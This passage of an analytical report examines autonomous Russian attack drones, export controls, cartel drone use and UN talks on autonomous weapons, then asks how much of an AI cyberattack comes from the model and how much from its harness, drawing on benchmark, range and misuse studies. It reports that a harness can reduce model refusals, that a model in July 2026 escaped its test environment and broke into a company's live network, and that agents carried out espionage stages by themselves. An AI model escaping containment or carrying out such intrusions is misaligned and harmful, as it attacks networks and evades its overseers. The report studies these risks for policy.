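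A drone without a radio may still be attacking a target whose position someone set before launch, as with many older weapons. To show that the drone chose the target itself, investigators need to know what its software does or see it respond to something its operators could not have planned for. Bondar cites one such case from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

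The date of that attack weakens it as evidence that the drones chose their own targets. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so the drones used in May may have had them too, in which case an operator could have redirected the group. A similar incident involving later drones without modems would be stronger evidence.

There is less evidence that the drones cooperate. People have seen V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and regroup after losing one. The drones have distinctive markings on their wings, and Bondar suggests that these may help them recognise each other by camera. She says this is an inference and cannot be confirmed.

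Much of the technical evidence also comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has the wreckage but is a party to the war and has an interest in publicizing a frightening Russian weapon. Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers are a useful check on how the drones perform at the front, but not an independent one. Still, the absence of a modem is a simple physical fact that other specialists could verify. It is reasonable to accept that Russia has flown attack drones with no operator in contact. The drones probably selected their own targets and possibly coordinated by sight.

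Even if all of this is right, such weapons seem to be rare. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that activists who want to restrict them believe drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

### Why training mattered more than the machines

Bondar's broadest conclusion is that "training, not hardware alone, determines battlefield outcomes". When Russia invaded in 2022, its army had no organised drone courses and an unreliable supply of drones, and volunteers filled the gap. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel that year, and it grew from a small group of engineers into a network of training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. Its courses usually last two to three months, while some ordinary contract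 soldiers may go to the front after three weeks of training in total.

Soldiers at the schools also tried out new drones during their courses and reported problems to the engineers, who changed the designs. The schools used lessons from the front in the next course. In August 2025 Archangel also began helping the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov choose which independent designs to produce in large numbers.

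The defence ministry copied the model. In August 2024 it set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre. Its instructors fight, then go to other parts of the front to open local schools and spread what they have learned. Ukrainian units reported sudden changes in Russian drone tactics and better coordination. Russia then created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, with Rubicon as its leading unit.

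Rubicon's record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, because the ministry built the unit partly from elite volunteer formations and many of its people were already skilled. Comparing similar groups of soldiers with and without the training would give stronger evidence, but armies don't run such experiments in the middle of a war. Russia's national programme for unmanned aircraft also lists the shortage of trained technical staff as a bottleneck, and the state expects to need a million specialists by 2030. It now teaches drone skills to schoolchildren through youth organisations such as the Voin Center, which opened in 2023 and has more than 20 regional branches.

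Rubicon's travelling instructors resemble the Soviet scientists who went to help the plant at Stepnogorsk, but drone skills spread faster. A drone school can train a new class every few months, while the plant needed years. People skilled in combining and using drones are scarce at any given time, but a state with money, recruits and daily practice can train more of them.

Integration is therefore a poor place for outsiders to apply controls in this case, because the integrator is a government at war, with volunteers and companies working for it and no regulator above it. Russia's draft AI law, published for discussion in March 2026, would regulate civilian developers but exempt defence and security entirely. Bondar expects this to leave military development unconstrained.

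### Whose parts are in the wreckage

If Russia's software is freely available and its integrators are out of reach, only the parts could be restricted. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of electronics from captured and crashed Russian weapons, which listed more than 5,350 components in January 2026. Bondar selected the 705 processors, memory units and sensors that came from drones and could support onboard AI. She sorted them by the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

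| Kind of part | Number found | Share from US companies | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland 23%, Netherlands 8% |
| Memory and storage | 122 | 69% | None above 10% among the main countries |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China 16%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 14% |

American companies account for more than half of the total and Chinese companies for less than 9%. Most of the parts are commercial electronics also used in civilian products, including small Nvidia computers of a kind that robot builders use. Specialists found these computers in a V2U, in an Iranian Shahed-type drone, which Russia also makes, and in a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

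The table overstates how much AI there is in Russian drones, because Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI software. She notes that having such parts doesn't prove that a drone was autonomous. The sample also includes only drones that came down where Ukraine could collect them and that specialists chose to take apart. The shares are based on where manufacturers have their headquarters, which may be far from the factory and from the shop that sold the part to Russia.

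China makes few of the AI-relevant parts but has become the main channel through which Russia gets them. After the United States and its allies tightened their controls in 2022, their direct exports to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Goods also went through other countries, including India. India has not joined the sanctions, so its companies can legally export many electronics to Russia under Indian law, and Bondar cites reports from 2024 that it had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology. One shipment route carried servers with Nvidia chips worth $300 million. Those are data-centre machines, useful for training AI models, and would not fit in a small drone.

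The small onboard computers are a poor chokepoint. Every drone with onboard AI needs a processor, but a project that loses its preferred one can often use another. Graphics processors are the most effective because they do many calculations at once. Other processors can often run the same programs, though more slowly or with poorer results, and the Molniya's simple tracking software needs little computing power.

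Sellers also find it harder than DNA makers do to recognise a dangerous order. When an electronics distributor receives an order for a standard module, nothing about the module shows whether the buyer is building a warehouse robot or a weapon. The distributor can check the buyer, but the buyer may resell the module.

Aircraft parts that have nothing to do with AI may offer more leverage. The V2U has Chinese electric motors and batteries, and it can't fly without such parts, however good its software is. Since September 2023 China has required licences to export certain drone engines, infrared cameras and other equipment. Ukrainian manufacturers also depend on Chinese parts, so these limits can hold back the defender as well as the attacker. Chinese officials decide on licences case by case, and they could approve sales to one side while delaying them to the other. The effect of these controls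 therefore depends on China's interest in the war, whereas US controls depend on many companies that mostly want to comply but lose track of their products after the first sale.

### Stopping, delaying and raising the price

The database shows that controls have not stopped the supply, but not how many more drones Russia would have built without them. Controls can also work by making parts more expensive or delaying them, and the two affect a drone programme differently.

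A rise in processor prices affects cheap drones most. If a drone's processor costs $50 (an invented figure) and smuggling triples its price, a $300 drone now costs $400, and the same budget buys a quarter fewer of them. The price of a $50,000 drone rises by only 0.2%. A control that barely changes the price of an expensive weapon could therefore still reduce the number of cheap ones, though by much less if the government spent more, as governments at war tend to.

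A delay is different because it mostly disrupts a buyer's supply once. If parts start to take three months longer to arrive, the factory may run short for three months. After that, deliveries arrive every month as before, but the factory has to choose its parts three months earlier. This can be a handicap when designs change quickly. The V2Us that fell in October 2025 no longer had the modems that were in July's drones, so three months is about the time between one version and the next. A large enough stockpile would remove the handicap, but it would also leave the factory with older parts.

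Sanctions seem to have most hurt the companies with the most elaborate plans. Bondar lists dependence on foreign parts among the reasons firms such as Kronshtadt struggle, along with long development times, bureaucracy and reliance on government contracts. Molniya's designers instead chose common civilian parts, partly because they are so hard to restrict. Sanctions therefore pushed makers towards simpler designs, but those were the ones Russia could produce in large numbers, so the result may not have been what the sanctioning governments wanted.

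Controls can also force engineers to combine whatever parts they can get, the kind of integration problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in weapons programmes. The V2U's makers solved that problem when they fitted an American computer together with Chinese electronics, but there is no public record of how long this took. A failed drone test wastes little time or money, so mismatched parts probably cause less trouble than they would in a factory that grows living organisms.

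Export controls on drone parts may be worth having if they make each drone a little more expensive without adding much cost for legitimate buyers. But they will not prevent AI-guided drones, and once a government has restricted the best-known modules, it will gain less from each further restriction, because the remaining parts are more ordinary and have more legitimate buyers.

### Cartels and insurgents

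Criminal and insurgent groups have quickly increased their use of armed drones without Russia's factories or its million planned specialists. In *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, Amaya (2026) cites around 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018, counted by Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence around the world. More than 72% of them took place between January 2025 and late August 2026, about 24 a month, compared with roughly two a month in the previous seven years.

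Counts for a single country vary by source. For Colombia, The Guardian gives ACLED's figures of 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. The ministry's 2025 total is more than twice as high, which could reflect different definitions or attacks on army units that never became public. Both series rise steeply, so attacks did increase, though by how much is uncertain. They also spread from 12 municipalities to 41 in a year. In Mexico, *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (Zarate, 2026) cites a study that identified about 220 incidents involving organised crime and drones between 2021 and 2025.

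The numbers are smaller in West Africa. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel. The Islamic State's West African branch was involved in 16 drone incidents, ten of them attacks and the rest surveillance. ACLED counts 469 armed groups worldwide that have used drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*. The figure covers rebels, militias and gangs, many of which may have used a drone only once or twice.

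These counts are about drones and provide almost no evidence about AI. The experts Amaya interviewed attribute the growth to other factors. Criminals in the region first used drones to smuggle goods into prisons, with recorded cases since 2014. Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, says that groups have gone from experimenting to "structured and repeatable operational use" in surveillance, logistics, attack, signalling and coordination. He is describing organisations learning to use a product, much as Russian units did, and his account would make sense even if the drones had no AI.

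The main claim that AI is already helping such groups comes from Lyammouri, an analyst in the Al Jazeera article. He says that offline AI tools are speeding up the shift to drones in the Sahel, partly by helping drones avoid detection and jamming. He adds that groups use these tools to produce training material, images and press releases, and the article names Mistral as an example of one.

The part of the claim about press releases is easy to believe, because an open-weight language model can write one on a laptop. The part about drones needs better evidence. A language model such as Mistral's is not the kind of program that recognises objects in a drone's camera or steers the aircraft. A group might ask it for technical advice, but that would only help with planning and would not make the drone autonomous. Taking apart one of the drones and examining its computer, as specialists did with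 the V2U, would settle the question. Until someone publishes such an examination, the Sahel case supports the view that armed groups use AI more for office work than in their aircraft.

Armed groups gain from improvements to single parts, such as a longer-lasting battery or a camera that sees further, and from changes that make the whole drone cheaper and easy for a newcomer to fly with little practice. Controls on parts target the first kind of change. A group that buys complete consumer drones benefits mostly from the second, because the manufacturer has already integrated the parts. An export licence for processors will not affect such a group.

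For the same reason, a group's limits today are a poor guide to its limits in a few years. Ukrainian developers are writing guidance software as a separate product so that it fits many aircraft, which helps an army upgrade its existing drones. But this could also put the hardest part of the integrator's work into a program that someone can copy. If such programs spread beyond the armies that use them, a group would need less skill to make its drones autonomous, and controlling who can obtain the software would matter most. No public evidence shows that this has happened on any scale.

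Onboard guidance would also help a cartel less than an army, because it is most valuable where the other side jams radio links heavily, as both sides do in Ukraine. Criminals have little reason to pay for autonomy where the police have little jamming equipment. That reason will grow as more police forces buy jammers, so AI-guided drones may spread among criminals as police jamming becomes more common.

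### A rule about use

A government can also restrict how people use the finished weapon instead of restricting the software or the parts. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, aim to do this. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026, and ABC News reports that after a week they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding.

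Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted more, and had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries favour binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed such rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

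Reactions to the decision differed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that governments had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. The agreement keeps Russia and the United States in the discussion, and a treaty without the countries that build these weapons would have limited effect on the battlefield.

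A rule on use has an advantage over controls on parts because nobody has to distinguish a dangerous processor from a harmless one. The rule applies to whoever decides that a machine may choose and attack a target, so a farmer's drone with the same computer as a V2U wouldn't break it. The duty falls on the integrator, which in war is usually a state and so can sign a treaty. Russia is unlikely to impose such a duty on its own army through domestic law, so an international rule may be the only way to impose one.

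Checking compliance would be hard, because much of the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may lie in its software. An update could let a drone that had waited for a person's decision act without one. The V2U's missing modem gave investigators a clue, but a drone with a working radio might still choose its own targets whenever the link failed or its operators preferred. Inspectors would need records of what the operator saw and ordered, and an army at war would be reluctant to hand those over. A rule might still change how armies train, what they buy and which orders officers are willing to give, even if outsiders could seldom prove a breach.

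Cartels and insurgents would not sign a treaty, and killing people with a drone is already a crime. A treaty would affect them mainly by reducing how many autonomous weapons states produce, lose or pass on. It would work better if major suppliers supported it. Most of Russia's restricted electronics pass through China. Bondar notes that China has repeatedly emphasised international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible. But the convention decides by consensus, so any one country will be able to block whatever text the negotiators bring back in 2028.

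## How much of an AI cyberattack comes from the model, and how much from the tools around it?

Nobody has measured exactly how much of an AI cyberattack's success comes from the model and how much from its harness, the tools around it. Tests from 2026 suggest that a harness helps most when a model can almost break into a network by itself, and adds little when the model is far too weak for the target or already strong enough. The best models now take over weakly defended test networks with almost no harness, but only the newest succeed against a better protected one. There is much less evidence about networks whose staff respond to the attack.

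### When the integrator's work is software

Integration in a cyberattack consists mostly of software, while in the laboratory and on the battlefield it requires manual work, machines and training. A drone unit that adopts a new aircraft has to train its own people, but someone who obtains a working harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can copy it in seconds. A model can also help write the harness, since programming is one of the things models do best.

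The model can also act directly. Active Site's beginners received advice and then had to carry it out at the bench, where many went wrong. An AI agent on a computer network issues the commands, reads the results and tries again, so its user doesn't need to understand what it is doing. Failed attempts matter little in a test, but in a real attack a clumsy one can alert the people who run the network.

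Skill at building a harness is therefore a weaker barrier than laboratory skill, because people without it can use a good harness that someone else shares or sells. It is not yet clear how much a harness adds to a given model, or whether the best models still need one.

### Eighteen models without a harness

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in September, the consulting firm Booz Allen introduced the Cyber Weapon Index to try to measure models by themselves. The firm had 18 American and Chinese models attack a test version of a company network. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other supporting software. Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs rather than from the models' own reports.

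The index is the average of two scores. The intrusion score reflects how far a model gets through seven stages, from scouting the network to taking full administrative control of it, with and without a stolen login. The flaw-finding score reflects whether it can discover weaknesses in finished software without seeing the source code. Six of the 18 results show the spread:

| Model | Intrusion | Flaw-finding | Index |
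|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 55 | 43 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 39 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9 | 0 | 4 |

All but one of the models got into the network, and four took full control of it at least once, but Booz Allen credits only Mythos with completing the whole attack. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) concludes that a model gets full credit only if it takes control reliably.

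Booz Allen then gave "Claude Sonnet" an attack harness and reported that the combination rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and describes a 67-point gap "closed by plumbing".

The evidence does not show that the harness would close the whole gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness, and its discussion of harnesses is mostly about completing an intrusion. Sonnet scored 0 at finding flaws. If the harness raised its intrusion score to Mythos's 86 but left that 0 unchanged, Sonnet's index would be 43, a little over half of Mythos's 80. To close the whole gap, the harness would also have to enable Sonnet to find flaws.

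Booz Allen also gave no result for Mythos with the same harness. That result would show whether a harness brings models to the same level or improves them all. The intrusion test may be too easy to show this. In October, Claude Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, with and without a stolen login, yet the highest American intrusion score was still 86. That may be close to the highest score the test can give, so two systems of quite different strength could tie.

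Some of the gain from a harness may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one configuration and carry it out in another. The index therefore reflects both what a model can do and what its safeguards allow, so a low score does not always mean a weak model.

Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, though it says its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations of such models and harnesses already exist. Sanabria criticises the lack of cost figures and assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks. Booz Allen calls its network "defended" and says it had intrusion-detection sensors, but these can record an attack without stopping it.

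Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its finding, because on the day it published the index it launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to disrupt autonomous attacks by shaping what an AI attacker sees and trusts. In the press release, Booz Allen (2026) summarizes its finding as "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." It also says its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. The commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the slogan and the 95% figure, but it matters less for the model scores, which other testers' results broadly support.

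The current edition, which Booz Allen (2026) updated on October 28, covers 30 models and still tests them without a harness. Opus 5 leads, and three models now have what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability, up from one in the first edition. The best intrusion score by a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 in under two months because of a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which users can run on their own computers.

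### RAND's novices, and then no novices

Two RAND studies gave the same challenges to people and then to AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with some security background. Half could use leading AI models of 2025 as chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked challenges.

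Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that AI helped and that it helped novices more.

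Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started, through basic knowledge or motivation, more than it helped at every step. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more further messages.

In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents that ran on Anthropic's harness Claude Code with two publicly available Claude models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

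Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what even technically skilled people with chatbots had failed to do. This is plausible, but the second study included no novices. The researchers ran the agents themselves and could tell a stuck program from one that was still working. In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target.

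Both the model and the harness changed between the studies, and the person's role changed with them. In the first trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, decide what to try and keep going for hours, while in the second the agent did all of that. The team did not run the 2025 models in Claude Code or use the 2026 models as chatbots, so the two studies can't show how much the model and the harness each contributed.

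Together, the studies are still evidence against the idea that the integrator's skill is a lasting barrier. The harness was a commercial product developed without millions of dollars' worth of expertise in attacking networks, and an unskilled user would have had to do little more than install it. An equivalent change in biology would require a robot that does lab work for a beginner on request, and no company sells one yet.

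Some evidence suggests that human skill still matters when people and agents work together. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. The results came out in March, before RAND's second study, and the RAND agents hardly relied on a human partner.

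### What a larger budget buys

AISI has tested models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of them. One is a company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and the other is an industrial control system that requires seven.

AISI limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a model may process in each attempt. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Both models had the same limit, so the increase did not come from allowing more tokens. The best single attempt at any token limit reached 22 steps, work that would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The industrial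 range was harder, and the latest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no extra skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, describes the same pattern on other tasks. Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points.

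AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Raising the success rate through spending alone therefore gets steadily more expensive, though it starts out cheap. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. With a 30% success rate, that average works out to about $33 per success.

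Money is a third input, separate from the model and the harness, and attackers can spend more of it without any expertise. Its effect depends on the other two. Older models gained less from a larger budget than newer ones did, and AISI had to add software that helped the models keep track of a long attempt. AISI says it cannot precisely quantify how much harness design and model capability each contribute, but its comparison of several models in the same type of harness suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

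Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget rose from 2 million to 10 million. A developer that tests with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model is much less dangerous than it is.

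### Newer models on harder networks

The best models soon surpassed AISI's February results. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete the industrial range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10.

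AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest, Zero Energy. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier company range, which was small and weakly defended. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers planted no route for an attacker to find, and the design went through a security review. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

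Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That largely answers Sanabria's worry that AI attacks might cost too much to attract criminals, at least for a model without safeguards. Thesis9 also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

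Irregular found a similar jump between the same two generations of OpenAI models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware rose as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate test that requires a model to plan a whole attack and recover from failures, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Harness builders have usually handled recovery in software, so a model that can recover unaided depends less on its harness.

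These results are the best evidence that the model matters. The newer models took over Zero Energy in every attempt, while the older model never did. But a better harness might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol get further, and nobody has published a test of this.

### What small models can find when someone narrows the search

Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argues the opposite. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published flaws the model had found in widely used software but gave only selected organisations access to the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports giving two of those flaws to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

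The second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. One model recovered the full analysis and another part of it. The other six missed the central problem, and one of them called the code robust. The models' rankings also changed from task to task. Fort concludes that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around the model, where people build in their expertise, and that Anthropic's account overstates how exclusive Mythos's abilities are.

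The objection is that Fort's models did not have to search for the flaw. AISLE gave them the short piece of code that contained it, often with a hint about what to consider, whereas Mythos started from whole programs, which is much harder. Fort acknowledges this and says the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but he replies that a well-designed harness would narrow the search in the same way.

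If that reply is right, the harness does the hardest part of the work, but other tests give this mixed support. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave several models the complete files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw. AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheaper models in its own system, but did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way. A good harness seems to let weaker models find simpler flaws, but there is less evidence that it lets them find subtle ones.

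A second problem was that the models often reported a flaw in safe code. After a reader tested one of them on the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models on it three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

Repaired code closely resembles the flawed original, so telling them apart is unusually hard. But even at a much lower rate, false alarms would outnumber the few real flaws in a large program. The same problem would affect a drone looking for rare targets. Fort argues that the system around the model has to filter out these errors. If he is right, that system is a large part of the achievement, and his experiment didn't test it.

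The experiment also tested only the models' analysis. AISLE asked them how someone might exploit a flaw, and none found the solution that made Mythos's attack work, though some proposed others, which AISLE did not test. Fort says his tests do not show that open models can find a flaw and turn it into a working attack by themselves. His evidence supports the view that recognising a known kind of flaw no longer requires a top model, but it does not show that a small model with a good harness equals Mythos.

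### What real attackers ask for

Anthropic's records show what attackers tried to do with AI, whereas tests measure what it can do for someone who uses it well. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 actions into a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm.

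Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks, and about 69% used it to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Real attackers therefore seldom used AI for the stages that the laboratory tests emphasise, at least until early 2026. The 54 who did had a higher average risk score (56.4) than the whole group (46.8).

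The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw low- and mid-skill users turning to models for live operations. A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, which implies that skill explains roughly 8% of the variation in that score between accounts.

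About 80% of the accounts in the records misused Claude Code, which supports the harness argument. But people who used only the chat window had much the same risk scores, which weakens it. If an off-the-shelf harness were enough to make someone dangerous, its users should have scored higher. However, the scores reflect what people asked for and might achieve, so they can't show whether attackers with a harness succeeded more often.

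The highest-scoring attacker did stand out for its harness. The group ran an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, that compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 of the catalogued methods, more than the typical account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score of 100 to the harness it had built, through which Claude carried out successive stages of the attack by itself. People set the goals and directed the final removal of data.

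That is a single case, and the explanation came after the fact. The sample also includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about, so it would leave out someone running an open-weight model in a private harness. The records end in March 2026, before Mythos, GPT-6 Astra or RAND's second study.

Later events suggest that laboratory results carry over to some real networks. Booz Allen cites an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into the live network of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had built that model's set-up to attack Hugging Face. For ordinary crime, though, Sanabria sees little evidence that attackers commonly use AI to discover new flaws, and thinks they don't need to, because they can still exploit flaws that have been public for years. Sperisen and colleagues worry about the same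 easy targets, systems that have not been patched.

### Is the system or the model the better unit of risk?

Booz Allen and Fort treat the whole system as what matters, while the results of Mythos, Opus 5 and the Astra models suggest that a strong enough model needs little help. Both views can be right about different targets. Suppose that the chance of a successful attack follows an S-shaped curve:

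P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + h − d))

Here m is the strength of the model, h is the help from the harness, d is the difficulty of the target, and e is about 2.718. The example uses invented values for m, h and d. A weak model has m = 1, a middling one has m = 4 and a strong one has m = 8. The same harness adds 3 to each. The easy target has d = 6 and the hard one has d = 10.

| Model | Easy target, alone | Easy target, with harness | Hard target, alone | Hard target, with harness |
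|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Middling | 12% | 73% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong | 88% | 99% | 12% | 73% |

On the easy target, the harness adds 61 percentage points for the middling model but only 11 for each of the weak and strong models. A test on that target could therefore suggest that the harness accounts for nearly all of the result or that it hardly matters, depending on whether the tester used the middling model or the strong one. On the hard target, the strong model needs the harness, and the middling model fails with or without it.

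The published results roughly fit this pattern. Sonnet 5 on Booz Allen's network resembles the middling model on the easy target, and Mythos and Opus 5 resemble the strong one. GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy resembles the middling model on the hard target, although Irregular's and AISI's tests did not vary the harness. The formula is too simple because it assumes a harness helps every model equally. AISI found that newer models make better use of a long attempt, so a good harness may help a strong model more than a weak one.

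Better models therefore make the harness matter less for a given target, but the harness may matter again as defenders improve their networks and attackers move on to harder targets. This is a reason to test models with a good harness and a large budget, since a test without them can miss most of what a moderately capable model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that a better harness may still improve a model after such a test, which matters most for open-weight models.

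Model strength still seems to be the better guide to which attacks are newly possible. No harness has been shown to get an older model through Zero Energy or to help a small one find the subtlest flaws from scratch. For attacks that are already possible, a harness mostly determines how many people can carry them out and how cheaply. RAND's agents did only what an expert could have done by hand, but they did it in under an hour for someone who supplied almost no expertise.

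The main thing missing from these tests is defenders who respond. AISI says that its ranges have lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A harness might matter more in those tests, because an attacker who keeps getting thrown out has to recover and change plans. But a stronger model might do that without a harness, or vigilant defenders might stop the attack either way. Booz Allen's 95% is so far the only number anyone has offered.

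## What can controls on models achieve, and for how long?

Controls on the strongest AI models can keep new cyberattack capabilities from most attackers for roughly four to seven months, the time that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. Defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws in software, but so far repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. A similar delay might help in biology, though there is less evidence about how long it would last. These controls do almost nothing to limit the narrow software that guides drones.

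In cybersecurity, the model is a sensible place for a control because it is the part an attacker can't easily copy. A harness is ordinary software that anyone can share, but a model that stays on its developer's computers is available only on the developer's terms.

### Which controls survive the release of the weights

Developers start by training a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get past those refusals, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that check for signs of misuse, and looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. It sets the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

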